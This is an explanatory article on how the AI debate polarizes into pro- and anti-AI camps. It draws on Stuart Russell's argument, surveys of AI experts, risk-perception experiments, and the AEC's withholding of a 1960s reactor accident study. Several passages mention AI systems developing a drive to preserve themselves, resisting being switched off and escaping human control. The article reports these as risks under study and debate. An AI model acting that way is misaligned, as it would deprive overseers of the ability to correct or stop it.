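# Pro-AI and anti-AI camps: how the AI debate polarizes, and the precedents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops

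## The worry that naming AI's risks counts as being against AI

Public debate over artificial intelligence (AI) covers its benefits, the harms it already does, and the possibility that systems more capable than people will escape human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has warned that this debate could polarize in a particularly harmful way, into a pro-AI camp and an anti-AI camp. People in these camps, which need not be political parties, would argue over whether to support or oppose AI itself and would judge claims about risk by which side they help. Anyone who pointed out a danger would then look like an enemy of the technology. Safety work (research, testing, disclosure and rules that help find and reduce a technology's risks) would suffer because the people best placed to do it would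 have a reason to keep quiet.

Russell takes this pattern from older disputes, mainly those over nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, or GMOs, whose genes engineers have altered. Whether those disputes went as he describes, and whether the AI debate is following the same course, are questions of fact.

### The argument in *Human Compatible*

Russell makes the argument in chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of machines more intelligent than their makers. A shorter version appeared the same year in the magazine IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Russell had noticed that his colleagues in AI research tended to take any mention of a risk from advanced AI as a proposal to ban AI research. He grants that this inference would make some sense if the only worry were what he calls the gorilla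 problem, which is whether humans can stay in control of more intelligent machines, given how gorillas have fared beside humans. Never building the machines would be one sure way to avoid that problem. But most recent discussion, he writes, concerns the King Midas problem, in which a machine does exactly what its designers asked and they asked for the wrong thing. That problem calls for better design. Similarly, engineers who discuss how a reactor's containment might fail want stronger containment and don't oppose nuclear physics.

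Scientists have restrained their own research before. Biologists worried about splicing genes between organisms met at Asilomar in California in 1973 and 1975. They agreed first on a moratorium and then on safety guidelines, and the US National Institutes of Health largely adopted the guidelines. A later consensus against heritable changes to the human genome has held almost everywhere. Russell thinks this precedent applies only partly to AI, because editing an embryo is an easily recognised act that needs special equipment, whereas in 2019 he knew of no plausible form for a rule curtailing AI research.

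His picture of the two camps comes from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel, in which a country quarrels over whether its machines will come to rule it. The pro-machinists think the risk is minimal or nonexistent, while the anti-machinists think it can't be overcome unless people destroy every machine. Neither camp sees any point in working on how to keep control of the machines, so nobody does.

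Russell calls such a debate tribal, meaning that each side distrusts the other and refuses to concede any reasonable point that might help it. He claims that "all the major technological issues of the twentieth century" succumbed to tribalism in varying degrees, and names nuclear power, GM crops and fossil fuels. He makes this very large claim in one paragraph without case histories, but he does list the symptoms. People on the pro side deny or conceal risks and call their critics Luddites, after the English weavers who fought the mechanical loom. People on the anti side hold that the risks have no solution. Someone on the pro side who is too honest about a problem looks like a traitor to their own side. So does an opponent who discusses mitigation, which means lowering a risk without giving up the technology, because the anti side has come to regard the technology itself as evil. Only the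 most extreme voices are left to speak for each side, and the other side is least likely to listen to them.

Treating candour as treason does more harm on the pro side than on the anti side. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the loss of honest insiders particularly unfortunate, since the pro side usually includes most of the people qualified to solve the problem. Reactor engineers, for example, know where a reactor is weak and would have to redesign it. If speaking openly about those weaknesses ends careers, the public loses both a warning and the people most likely to fix the problem. An opponent who keeps quiet about a possible fix does less direct damage, but still does some, because safety rules need people to push for them and a movement that will accept no fix cannot ask for a particular one.

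Russell did not think the AI debate had reached this state when he wrote. Part of his evidence that it might is an anecdote about meeting some of the advisers of David Cameron, then the British prime minister, at 10 Downing Street in 2016. They feared that the AI debate was starting to resemble the European one over GMOs, which in their view had led to premature and overly restrictive rules on production and labelling. Russell thought they had a point, but his own fear was that too little work would be done on the risks. Polarization could lead to either outcome, and people who cite the GMO precedent do not always say which they mean.

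Russell also gave examples from the debate over AI itself. In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", a group that Russell reckoned would include Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Bill Gates. A report from AI100, a long-running project to study the future of AI, said that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell knew of no earlier case of serious AI researchers saying this in public, and he attributed it to an instinct to "circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on the field.

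### Why concern and support are compatible

Two remarks in the book show the attitude clearly. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, complained that gloomy predictions "often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in an exchange with Elon Musk, "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars".

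Russell has two replies. First, without potential benefits, nobody would have an economic or social reason to do AI research, so there would be no danger of reaching human-level AI. Second, if people fail to mitigate the risks, the benefits will not arrive, and he cites the decline of the nuclear industry after its accidents as an example. The first reply is enough to answer the charge that people who worry about AI deny its benefits. The second is a historical claim, and its strength depends on the nuclear example.

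Suppose a technology brings a benefit worth 100 and carries a 5% chance of an accident that costs 1,000. The expected loss is 50, which leaves a net value of 50, so a supporter should go ahead. Now suppose that safety work costing 10 cuts the chance of an accident to 1%. The expected loss falls to 10 and the net value rises to 100 − 10 − 10 = 80, so a supporter who acts on a warning about the risk ends up 30 better off, on average, than one who dismisses it as an attack.

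The same calculation explains the two camps. Someone who puts the risk at zero sees a benefit of 100, which safety work would only reduce to 90. Someone who puts it at 15%, and believes that nothing can lower it, sees a net loss of 50 and wants the technology gone. Both are reasoning correctly from their own estimates. Only someone who thinks the risk is both real and reducible has a reason to give up 10 for safety work. *Human Compatible* takes this view of AI, calling the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable".

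The size of the loss matters, however. People who fear human extinction would say that 1,000 is too low. If the loss is 1,000,000 and the other figures stay the same, the technology is worth having only if the chance of disaster is below about one in 11,000. Someone who accepts those figures can favour AI in principle but oppose every advanced system currently proposed, which makes him hard for others to distinguish from a member of the anti-AI camp.

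### Tribalism, unfamiliarity or honest disagreement

Russell infers a motive from what people say, sometimes on thin evidence. He says only that he suspects tribalism in the AI100 report, because its claim about superhuman machines came without arguments. He also quotes the report's warning that public fear could slow AI down or drive it underground, and paraphrases the message as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding." But the reason given in the report is that slowing AI or driving it underground would impede work on safety and reliability. That reason may have been a pretext, or it may have been sincere.

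Researchers who dismiss a risk may be protecting their standing in their own group, an explanation psychologists have tested on other technologies. They may also never have encountered the arguments, or have encountered them and disagreed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tried to find out which by surveying 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for one's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) The experts rated their familiarity with various technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overblown. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve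 itself.

The individual answers do not divide the respondents neatly into these two apparent camps. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth held both opinions. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The respondents from industry, though fewer than twenty, rejected that statement more firmly than the safety researchers did.

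Field leans toward unfamiliarity as the explanation. One of the terms surveyed was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with quite different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it; 37% knew at least a little about it.) Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Another term, scalable oversight, covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with it, 15% believed that one can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

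There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger far-fetched seldom read up on it. The safety researchers in the sample, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, were both well read and worried, and could account for part of the correlation. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, in some cases one by Russell, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the arguments ought to have had some effect, though reading for under five minutes is a weak test. About one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those already interested in safety may have been the most likely to do so, in which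 case 78% is too high for the field as a whole.

The survey results are therefore at least as consistent with honest disagreement about what AI is as with tribalism. They cannot rule out tribalism, because Field asked people what they believed, while Russell's claim is about how they treat colleagues who disagree.

### Two camps, or more

The debate may also have more than two camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Over 30,000 people signed it. Many who work on AI policy and governance objected strongly, and *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as an emerging conflict of identities between two groups that both worry about AI. People in AI ethics focus on harms already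 under way, such as bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers. People in AI safety, or alignment, focus on future systems that might act against human interests and escape control.

The essay criticizes a stereotype of the dispute in which the ethicists accuse the safety people of sloppy science and of drawing money and attention away from present victims. In the same stereotype, the safety people answer that the ethicists dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and resort to insults such as "fearmongering". There is plenty of distrust and denigration between the two groups, but this tribalism evidently doesn't depend on one camp being for AI and the other against it, since both want responsible development and think that technology companies seldom take it seriously.

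Russell feared that researchers who named AI's risks would be accused of being against AI. One of the ethicists' complaints is the opposite, that researchers who warn of extinction are giving AI publicity. The ethicists argue that talk of extinction benefits AI companies because it makes their products sound immensely powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and helps the companies shape regulation.

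Axios' *The three realities of AI*, published in April 2026, sorts people by their experience of AI. Power users run AI agents around the clock. Doubters know AI through glitchy chatbots and viral failures, and do not use its full capabilities. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A doubter who thinks AI doesn't work might well sign the same petition against a data center as a resister who is worried because it does.

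Other writers count the camps differently. Schneier (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, described one faction worried about the far future, another worried about present harms, and a third motivated by revenue or national security. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) rejects the idea of a simple clash between two sides and lists at least six groups, including one that regards AI as a powerful but normal technology. In the same month, The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* described "warring camps" with a cautious middle. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* bears directly on Russell's complaint. It reports that the typical safety advocate is generally fond of technology and enjoys riding in a driverless taxi, while the left-leaning critics whom Justen calls "Bluesky AI" tend to dislike AI products more than people who expect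 AI to end the world do. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that receives money from a large funder of AI safety.

These totals differ because some observers count beliefs, others habits and others political alliances. However many factions there are, a vote on a bill has two sides, and people with little in common can end up on the same one. Partisan sorting, in which opinions on an issue line up with party membership, could make that two-way split permanent. Sorting is still incomplete in the United States, since both Justen and Texas Public Radio find enthusiasts for AI and bitter critics of it within Donald Trump's coalition.

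### Russell's position in 2026

Russell has kept up the argument. In 2023 he told an audience that the technical community had to get out of its "defensive crouch", and that it is no more anti-science to think about AI's downsides than it is anti-physics to say a neglected nuclear plant could explode (Fortune, 2023). In interviews since then, he has expressed both concern about AI and support for it. In February 2026, in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he praised AI's uses in science and medicine and said that human-level systems could give everybody the highest quality of living imaginable. He also said, as many critics of AI would not, that the media's figures for its energy use are exaggerated and its water use is nothing to worry about. In *TI pioneer*, from the Estonian broadcaster ERR, he named dangers along with fixes, such as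 safety locks built into chips and a cryptographic off-switch that a misbehaving system could not disable.

Russell's demands have since grown. In 2019 he wrote that those who discussed the risks generally avoided proposals to curtail research. In a question to him in *'AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct'* (February 2026), Sinha said he had been advocating a moratorium on further development until AI was safe. Russell replied that it "could be a very short moratorium" and that anyone who had safe human-level AI tomorrow should "go for it". But he then asked whether the tolerable chance of failure was one in a million or one in a trillion, so he evidently considers the possible loss enormous. He compares the requirement to those that aeroplanes and medicines must meet before sale. Researchers who take this as a proposal to halt their work are no longer misreading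 him by much.

Insiders have changed even more. In 2019, an engineer who spoke honestly about AI's risks put his standing in danger. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did. Another chief executive, whom he would not name, told him that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, this executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was something larger and irreversible. The remark is second-hand and anonymous, though NDTV quotes Russell as saying he has heard similar things privately from other company heads.

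Critics of these people usually call them hypocrites or salesmen rather than traitors. Amodei's warnings come from a company that builds the most advanced systems, and according to The Standard, opponents of regulation accuse people who worry about AI of fronting for firms that want rules to crush their rivals. Russell rejected this commercial explanation in September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He said that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies had signed a letter about the danger, and that people should take them at their word. Sam Altman spoke of extinction before OpenAI, the company he heads, existed, and Turing, who expected machines to take control, owned no technology shares in 1951. These examples show that the worry came before the commercial interest, but people may still profit from it now, even if their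 warnings are sincere.

### Questions to put to each case

Russell's signs are claims about conduct, so the history of a dispute can bear them out or contradict them. Five questions cover them:

- Did people on the pro side hide or deny risks? Hiding requires that they knew. Denial may have been an honest mistake.
- Did people on the anti side call the risks insoluble, and did they go on doing so when somebody offered a fix?
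- What happened to insiders who admitted a problem? Dismissal and ostracism are the obvious penalties, but a charge of lying for profit can discredit a warning just as well.
- What happened to opponents who were willing to discuss a fix?
- Did the problem itself go unworked? A debate can be thoroughly poisonous while engineers and regulators get on with the repairs, and then the harm that Russell fears most has not occurred.

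## Experiments on how people take sides over a technology's risks

Russell's signs describe how people in opposed camps behave, but not why. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several mechanisms, and the four experiments that best illustrate them concern nanotechnology, power generation, climate change and welfare payments, not AI. The mechanisms should be kept apart because they call for different responses. For instance, if people reject a warning because of who supports it, adding more facts will not help much.

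### Balanced information can divide people

Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence by whether accepting it would put a person at odds with their own group. This can be sensible for an individual. A man whose friends all regard environmental scares as an excuse for regulation could lose those friends by disagreeing with them, and his disagreement would not change any law.

To see this happening, researchers need a technology on which most people have not yet taken sides. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The study appeared in the journal Nature Nanotechnology in 2009. In December 2006, 1,862 American adults filled in an online questionnaire. About 1,500 of them read only a short neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs,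 one on benefits such as stain-resistant clothing and cheaper energy, and one on the worry that some particles might harm people who breathe them in. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores being more favourable.

The questionnaire also measured people's values. Hierarchical individualists respect established authority and dislike interference with markets, so Kahan and colleagues expected them to dismiss technological risks. The researchers expected egalitarian communitarians, who associate industry with inequality and selfishness, to take such risks seriously.

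Among people who read only the definition, the two groups hardly differed. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 and egalitarian communitarians 2.73, so the second group was, if anything, slightly keener on nanotechnology. Among people who read both paragraphs, the averages were 2.81 and 2.57 respectively. These shifts cancelled out, so the average for the whole sample barely moved, from 2.66 to 2.65, and would by itself suggest that the information had no effect.

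These shifts are small, at 0.16 for each group on a scale from 1 to 4. The 350 people were divided among four combinations of values, with fewer than 100 in each on average. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly. The experiment therefore supports a tendency for people who start with almost no disagreement to split along lines of value, but the split after reading two paragraphs was far too small to call them two camps.

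The study also casts doubt on the idea that people come to approve of a technology as they learn about it. Among those given only the definition, 81% of people who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Kahan and colleagues concluded that a general lack of worry about risk, found especially among individualists, made people both read about nanotechnology and approve of it. In Field's survey of AI experts, greater familiarity went with more worry, but that correlation doesn't show that familiarity caused the worry either.

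### One feeling for both risk and benefit

In the nanotechnology study, some 80% of people had heard little or nothing about the subject, yet 90% had an opinion on its risks and benefits from the outset, according to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009). One explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risks and benefits by their general feeling about a technology rather than weighing each separately, so those who like it think it useful and safe, and those who dislike it think the opposite.

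*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested this on 213 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read that the risks were high, one that the risks were low, one that the benefits were high, and one that the benefits were low. Each text covered only risks or only benefits, so students who judged the two separately had no reason to change their rating of the one not mentioned.

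Many students changed the other rating anyway. Those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61, but they also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Similarly, students who read that nuclear power could supply almost unlimited electricity without imported oil came to think it less risky, though they had learned nothing about its safety. But the texts moved the rating they were aimed at in only half of all cases, and the other rating moved as predicted in only 45% of those.

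This result has held up fairly well. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, registered their plans and then repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high risk lowered the rating of benefits by about 1.0 point, and texts about low risk raised it by 0.7. Texts about high benefits lowered the rating of risk by 0.6, but texts about low benefits did not raise it. Finucane and colleagues had found the same exception for nuclear power and food preservatives. Perhaps people know that a useless and dangerous product would not stay on the market for long. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect, since people might reach the same ratings by inference.

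Whatever its cause, the effect makes it harder to argue that AI is both very valuable and very dangerous. Russell's position requires listeners to accept both judgments, and so does the calculation in which a supporter pays for safety work. If a warning about risk also makes the technology seem less useful, then Zuckerberg's remark about safer cars, though a bad argument, describes fairly well how audiences may hear a warning. The finding also counts against enthusiasts, because a company that advertises only its product's benefits may lower the public's estimate of the risk without making the product safer.

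### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike what others propose to do about it. As Campbell put it in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies. In one, Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some read that the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and others that it was the free market, through new green technology. When the remedy was regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when it was the market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers, presumably because neither version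 offended them.

A study of crime found the same pattern among liberals. They expressed much more concern about violent intruders after reading that gun control would reduce such violence than after reading that it would increase it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). Without this study, the climate result could suggest that only conservatives reason this way. Campbell and Kay claim only that solution aversion may explain part of Republicans' climate scepticism.

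Solution aversion closely fits Russell's account of colleagues who took any mention of risk as a call for a ban. If Campbell and Kay are right, expecting a ban could itself make researchers doubt the risk. Researchers should then doubt a warning less when it comes with an engineering fix than when it comes with a call for a moratorium, as Russell's now does. A moratorium may still be necessary, even if asking for one makes researchers more skeptical of the risk.

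The mechanism might also explain the other camp. People who want to abolish a technology would not welcome a fix for its risks, because a fix removes the best reason for abolition, so they would have a motive to call the risks insoluble. Campbell and Kay did not test this, but Russell says opponents of a technology do it.

### Following the party

Most people never study a technology closely enough to estimate its risks themselves, and they may simply adopt their party's position. Political scientists call a statement of that position a party cue. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen measured how far such cues outweigh the content of a proposal. He showed liberal and conservative students a welfare plan that was either generous or strict, and told some of them which party's legislators supported it. Among students who weren't told, liberals tended to prefer the generous plan and conservatives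 the strict one. Students who were told backed whatever their own party backed, almost regardless of how much the plan would pay.

The effect appeared even when participants put careful thought into the task. In the last of four studies, Cohen found that the cue changed what people assumed about the policy's factual qualities and its moral meaning, so they may well have thought they were judging the policy on its merits. Participants denied that their party had influenced them, but they believed that parties influenced other people, especially their ideological adversaries. That belief alone could produce much of the distrust that Russell calls tribalism, since each side thinks that it is looking at the evidence while the other is following its group.

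Later evidence is mixed on how strong the cues are. A study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, summarized in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), found that people who received clear information about a policy were less likely to let party cues decide their opinion. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. The second result agrees with Cohen, but the first suggests that a policy's content can compete with party cues when people understand it. AI bills are long and technical, and few voters will see a clear summary of one, so party cues probably influence opinion more on these bills than on a familiar subject like welfare.

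### Two vaccines with different histories

Similar technologies can provoke different levels of conflict, which suggests that values and feelings do not decide everything. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) compares two such technologies, the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses can spread through sex and cause cancer. American health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. States added it to the vaccinations they required for school through their ordinary procedures, parents heard about it from their children's doctors, and there was little political conflict.

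Merck, the manufacturer of the HPV vaccine, first sought approval for girls only. After winning it in 2006, the company lobbied state legislatures to make vaccination compulsory for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore first heard of the vaccine from news about a political fight over sex, parental rights and the company's profits. Kahan and colleagues found in experiments that people with different values polarized over compulsory HPV vaccination, much as they did over nanotechnology.

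Kahan thinks the conflict over the HPV vaccine was avoidable and blames how the vaccine was introduced to the public. The comparison with the hepatitis B vaccine supports his view but isn't conclusive, because the vaccines differed in other ways. Hepatitis B also passes from mother to child at birth, so parents could accept that vaccine for a baby without thinking about sex. Still, the hepatitis B case shows that a subject can have plenty of potential for moral conflict without causing any. For AI, this means that whether a safety rule first comes from a standards body or from one party's election campaign could matter as much as what the rule requires.

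### How honest people can move apart

All this evidence is open to a serious objection. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that much of what looks like people defending an identity could equally be people trying to be accurate while trusting different sources. Such people would disagree more after reading the same report, even if none of them wanted to reach a particular conclusion.

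Suppose three readers each think there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. An expert then warns that it is dangerous. How far each reader should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the expert is to give the warning if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. The first reader trusts the expert and puts the ratio at 4, which brings the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. The second thinks the expert would give the warning whether or not the system is dangerous, so the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 20%. The third suspects deceit and thinks this expert is twice as likely to give the warning if the system is safe. That makes the ratio 0.5, and the odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. A second warning moves the readers further apart if each treats it as independent of the first.

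| Reader's view of the source | Likelihood ratio | Before | After one warning | After two warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Uninformative | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deceitful | 0.5 | 20% | 11% | 6% |

All three began in agreement and applied the rules of probability correctly, yet two identical warnings moved the first and the third 74 percentage points apart.

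This explanation fits some of the experiments more easily than others. Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment may have discounted the evidence because they reasoned that people who want more regulation would exaggerate the warming. Students in Cohen's experiment may have taken their party's support for a plan as a fair sign that it suited their values. Reactions to the nanotechnology text are harder to explain this way, because the text named no source to trust or distrust. But readers might have recognized nanotechnology as another industrial product with possible effects on health, and applied the opinion they already held about such products.

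An experiment could separate the explanations by having a trusted source deliver the unwelcome news. People who only want to be accurate should then change their minds, while people protecting an identity should resist or stop trusting the source. These motives are hard to tell apart outside an experiment, because groups also teach their members whom to trust.

Honest updating can also do harm. Suppose an engineer at an AI company reports a danger, and colleagues who respect him would normally think his warning four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If others persuade them that he is a traitor or wants publicity, they will judge the warning equally likely either way, so it won't change their estimate of the danger. Their reasoning is sound, but they have lost the information. Attacks on candid insiders can therefore stop safety work even among people who feel no loyalty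 to either camp.

### Evidence on AI itself

In a framing experiment, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against one complaint in the dispute between the AI ethics and AI safety groups, that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms, at least for the public's attention. The experiment did not test party cues, so it cannot show whether people would react differently if they thought the warning came from political opponents.

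Voting intention did help predict some respondents' support for AI regulation in a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a probability diagram whose arrows connect each answer to the answers that help predict it. They built one network for people who saw AI as a risk and another for people who saw it as an opportunity, and included the fifth of respondents who said "both" in each. By the researchers' measure, voting intention accounted for 21.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements on AI among people who saw AI as a risk, and none among those who saw it as an opportunity.

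So politics mattered more among people worried about AI, but the 21.4% makes the difference sound larger than it was. In the worried group, 95% of left-leaning voters and 87% of right-leaning ones wanted legal requirements. That gap can account for only about 2% of the variation in yes-or-no answers, so the published figure presumably refers to variation in the model's own predictions. This was also a survey, not an experiment, and Cremaschi and colleagues assumed in advance, rather than found, that politics could influence attitudes to AI but not the reverse.

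The same survey shows a pattern much like the affect heuristic. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 23% strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 64% of those who strongly disagreed. Some respondents may have inferred one belief from the other, but a chatbot's usefulness for daily chores is weak evidence about whether anyone can control a much more powerful system.

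German voters in 2023 differed a little by party on whether to have laws about AI, but their voting intention had practically no connection with whether they saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, or with whether they feared losing control of it.

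## Nuclear power in the United States, from the withheld accident studies to Three Mile Island

In the 1950s both American political parties supported nuclear power, the press was enthusiastic, and the few opinion polls on the subject found the public in favour. By the end of the 1970s the country had an organized anti-nuclear movement, and about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had melted. Nuclear power is Russell's first example of a technology whose debate turned tribal. Many internal papers from those years are now open, so historians can check what officials knew when they were reassuring the public.

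### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting the industry and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that a single agency could not do both, and that the AEC gradually lost the public's trust by putting promotion first. They wrote as official historians at the regulator that replaced the AEC, so they had no obvious reason to judge the AEC harshly.

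The conflict appeared within two years. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that they knew too little to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan this report. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking while his staff were still reviewing the application. The commissioners granted a construction permit by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the safety doubts before running the reactor. One of the three who voted for it said that waiting might delay a very important program.

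AEC officials never claimed that accidents were impossible. Their attitude in the 1950s was more optimism than denial. They thought a disaster was very unlikely and trusted engineers to answer the open questions in time.

By the late 1960s, they worried most about a loss-of-coolant accident. In an ordinary American reactor, water flows past the uranium fuel and carries off its heat. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. Control rods stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off enough heat to melt it unless an emergency system quickly floods the core with fresh water. Molten fuel could burn through the steel vessel that holds it, leaving only the containment, a strong building around the reactor, to keep the radioactivity in.

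### The 1957 study

Reactor builders wouldn't go ahead without insurance against such a disaster. Private insurers offered $60 million per reactor, and in 1957 Congress was considering a further $500 million from the government. The AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. *Containing the Atom* (1992), by J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes their report, WASH-740, and what followed it.

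In the worst case the scientists considered, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage, more than twelve times the total insurance on offer. They guessed that each reactor's yearly chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The range was so wide because nobody had enough experience of running reactors to narrow it. The AEC gave the report to Congress, which passed the insurance law with little debate.

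### The update that the AEC kept back

The insurance law was due to expire in 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, casually asked whether the agency would update WASH-740, the 1957 Brookhaven study. Some AEC staff expected better figures because engineers had added safety systems since then. But reactors had also grown. The new study assumed a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, which was at least five times as powerful as the one in the original and contained far more radioactive material.

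Kenneth Downes, who led the work at Brookhaven, considered the worst accident he could not rule out. In this accident, the core would melt, the safety systems would fail and the containment would have a large hole in it. Radioactivity could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania, and one early estimate put the deaths at 45,000. Downes and his colleagues refused to say how likely this was because they had no data.

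The AEC therefore hired another firm to estimate the probability. Its analysts could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 a year for each reactor. Simple arithmetic gives the same limit. American reactors of all kinds had run for about 1,500 reactor-years. If the true chance were one in 500 a year, the probability of getting through that period without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5%. A clean record of that length makes a higher chance implausible but cannot show that the real chance is lower. Showing in the same way that the chance is at most one in a million would take three million reactor-years without a catastrophe. The analysts believed, as a matter of judgment, that the real chance was much smaller than one in 500.

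These results gave the AEC the frightening worst case it needed to persuade Congress to renew the insurance, but it didn't want opponents of reactors to get hold of them. Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the division that developed civilian reactors, warned that opponents would ignore anything the AEC said about how improbable the accident was. An industry committee urged the agency to tell Congress only that the damage might be somewhat greater than in 1957. John Palfrey, one of the commissioners, at first wanted to publish the results. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities, so it would be telling residents that the risk was small enough for them while telling Congress that it was too large for the manufacturers.

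Palfrey lost the argument and then went along with the decision. In June 1965 the AEC told Congress in a two-page letter that accidents were even less likely than people had thought in 1957, but that the damage could be "substantially more". Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When David Pesonen, who had led a successful campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen did not believe him, and that October he accused the AEC in The Nation of suppressing the study. Nuclear critics got the papers in 1973 under the Freedom of Information Act.

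This is clear evidence of Russell's first sign, because the officials knew the figures and misled people who asked for them. They also had the motive Russell describes, a fear of helping the other side. Walker says in their defence that the update contained no important discovery about reactor safety. The drafts put the property damage at $17 billion instead of $7 billion, but the increase is hardly surprising for a much larger reactor. Concealing the study therefore did little direct harm to safety work, but it harmed the AEC by confirming its critics' suspicions.

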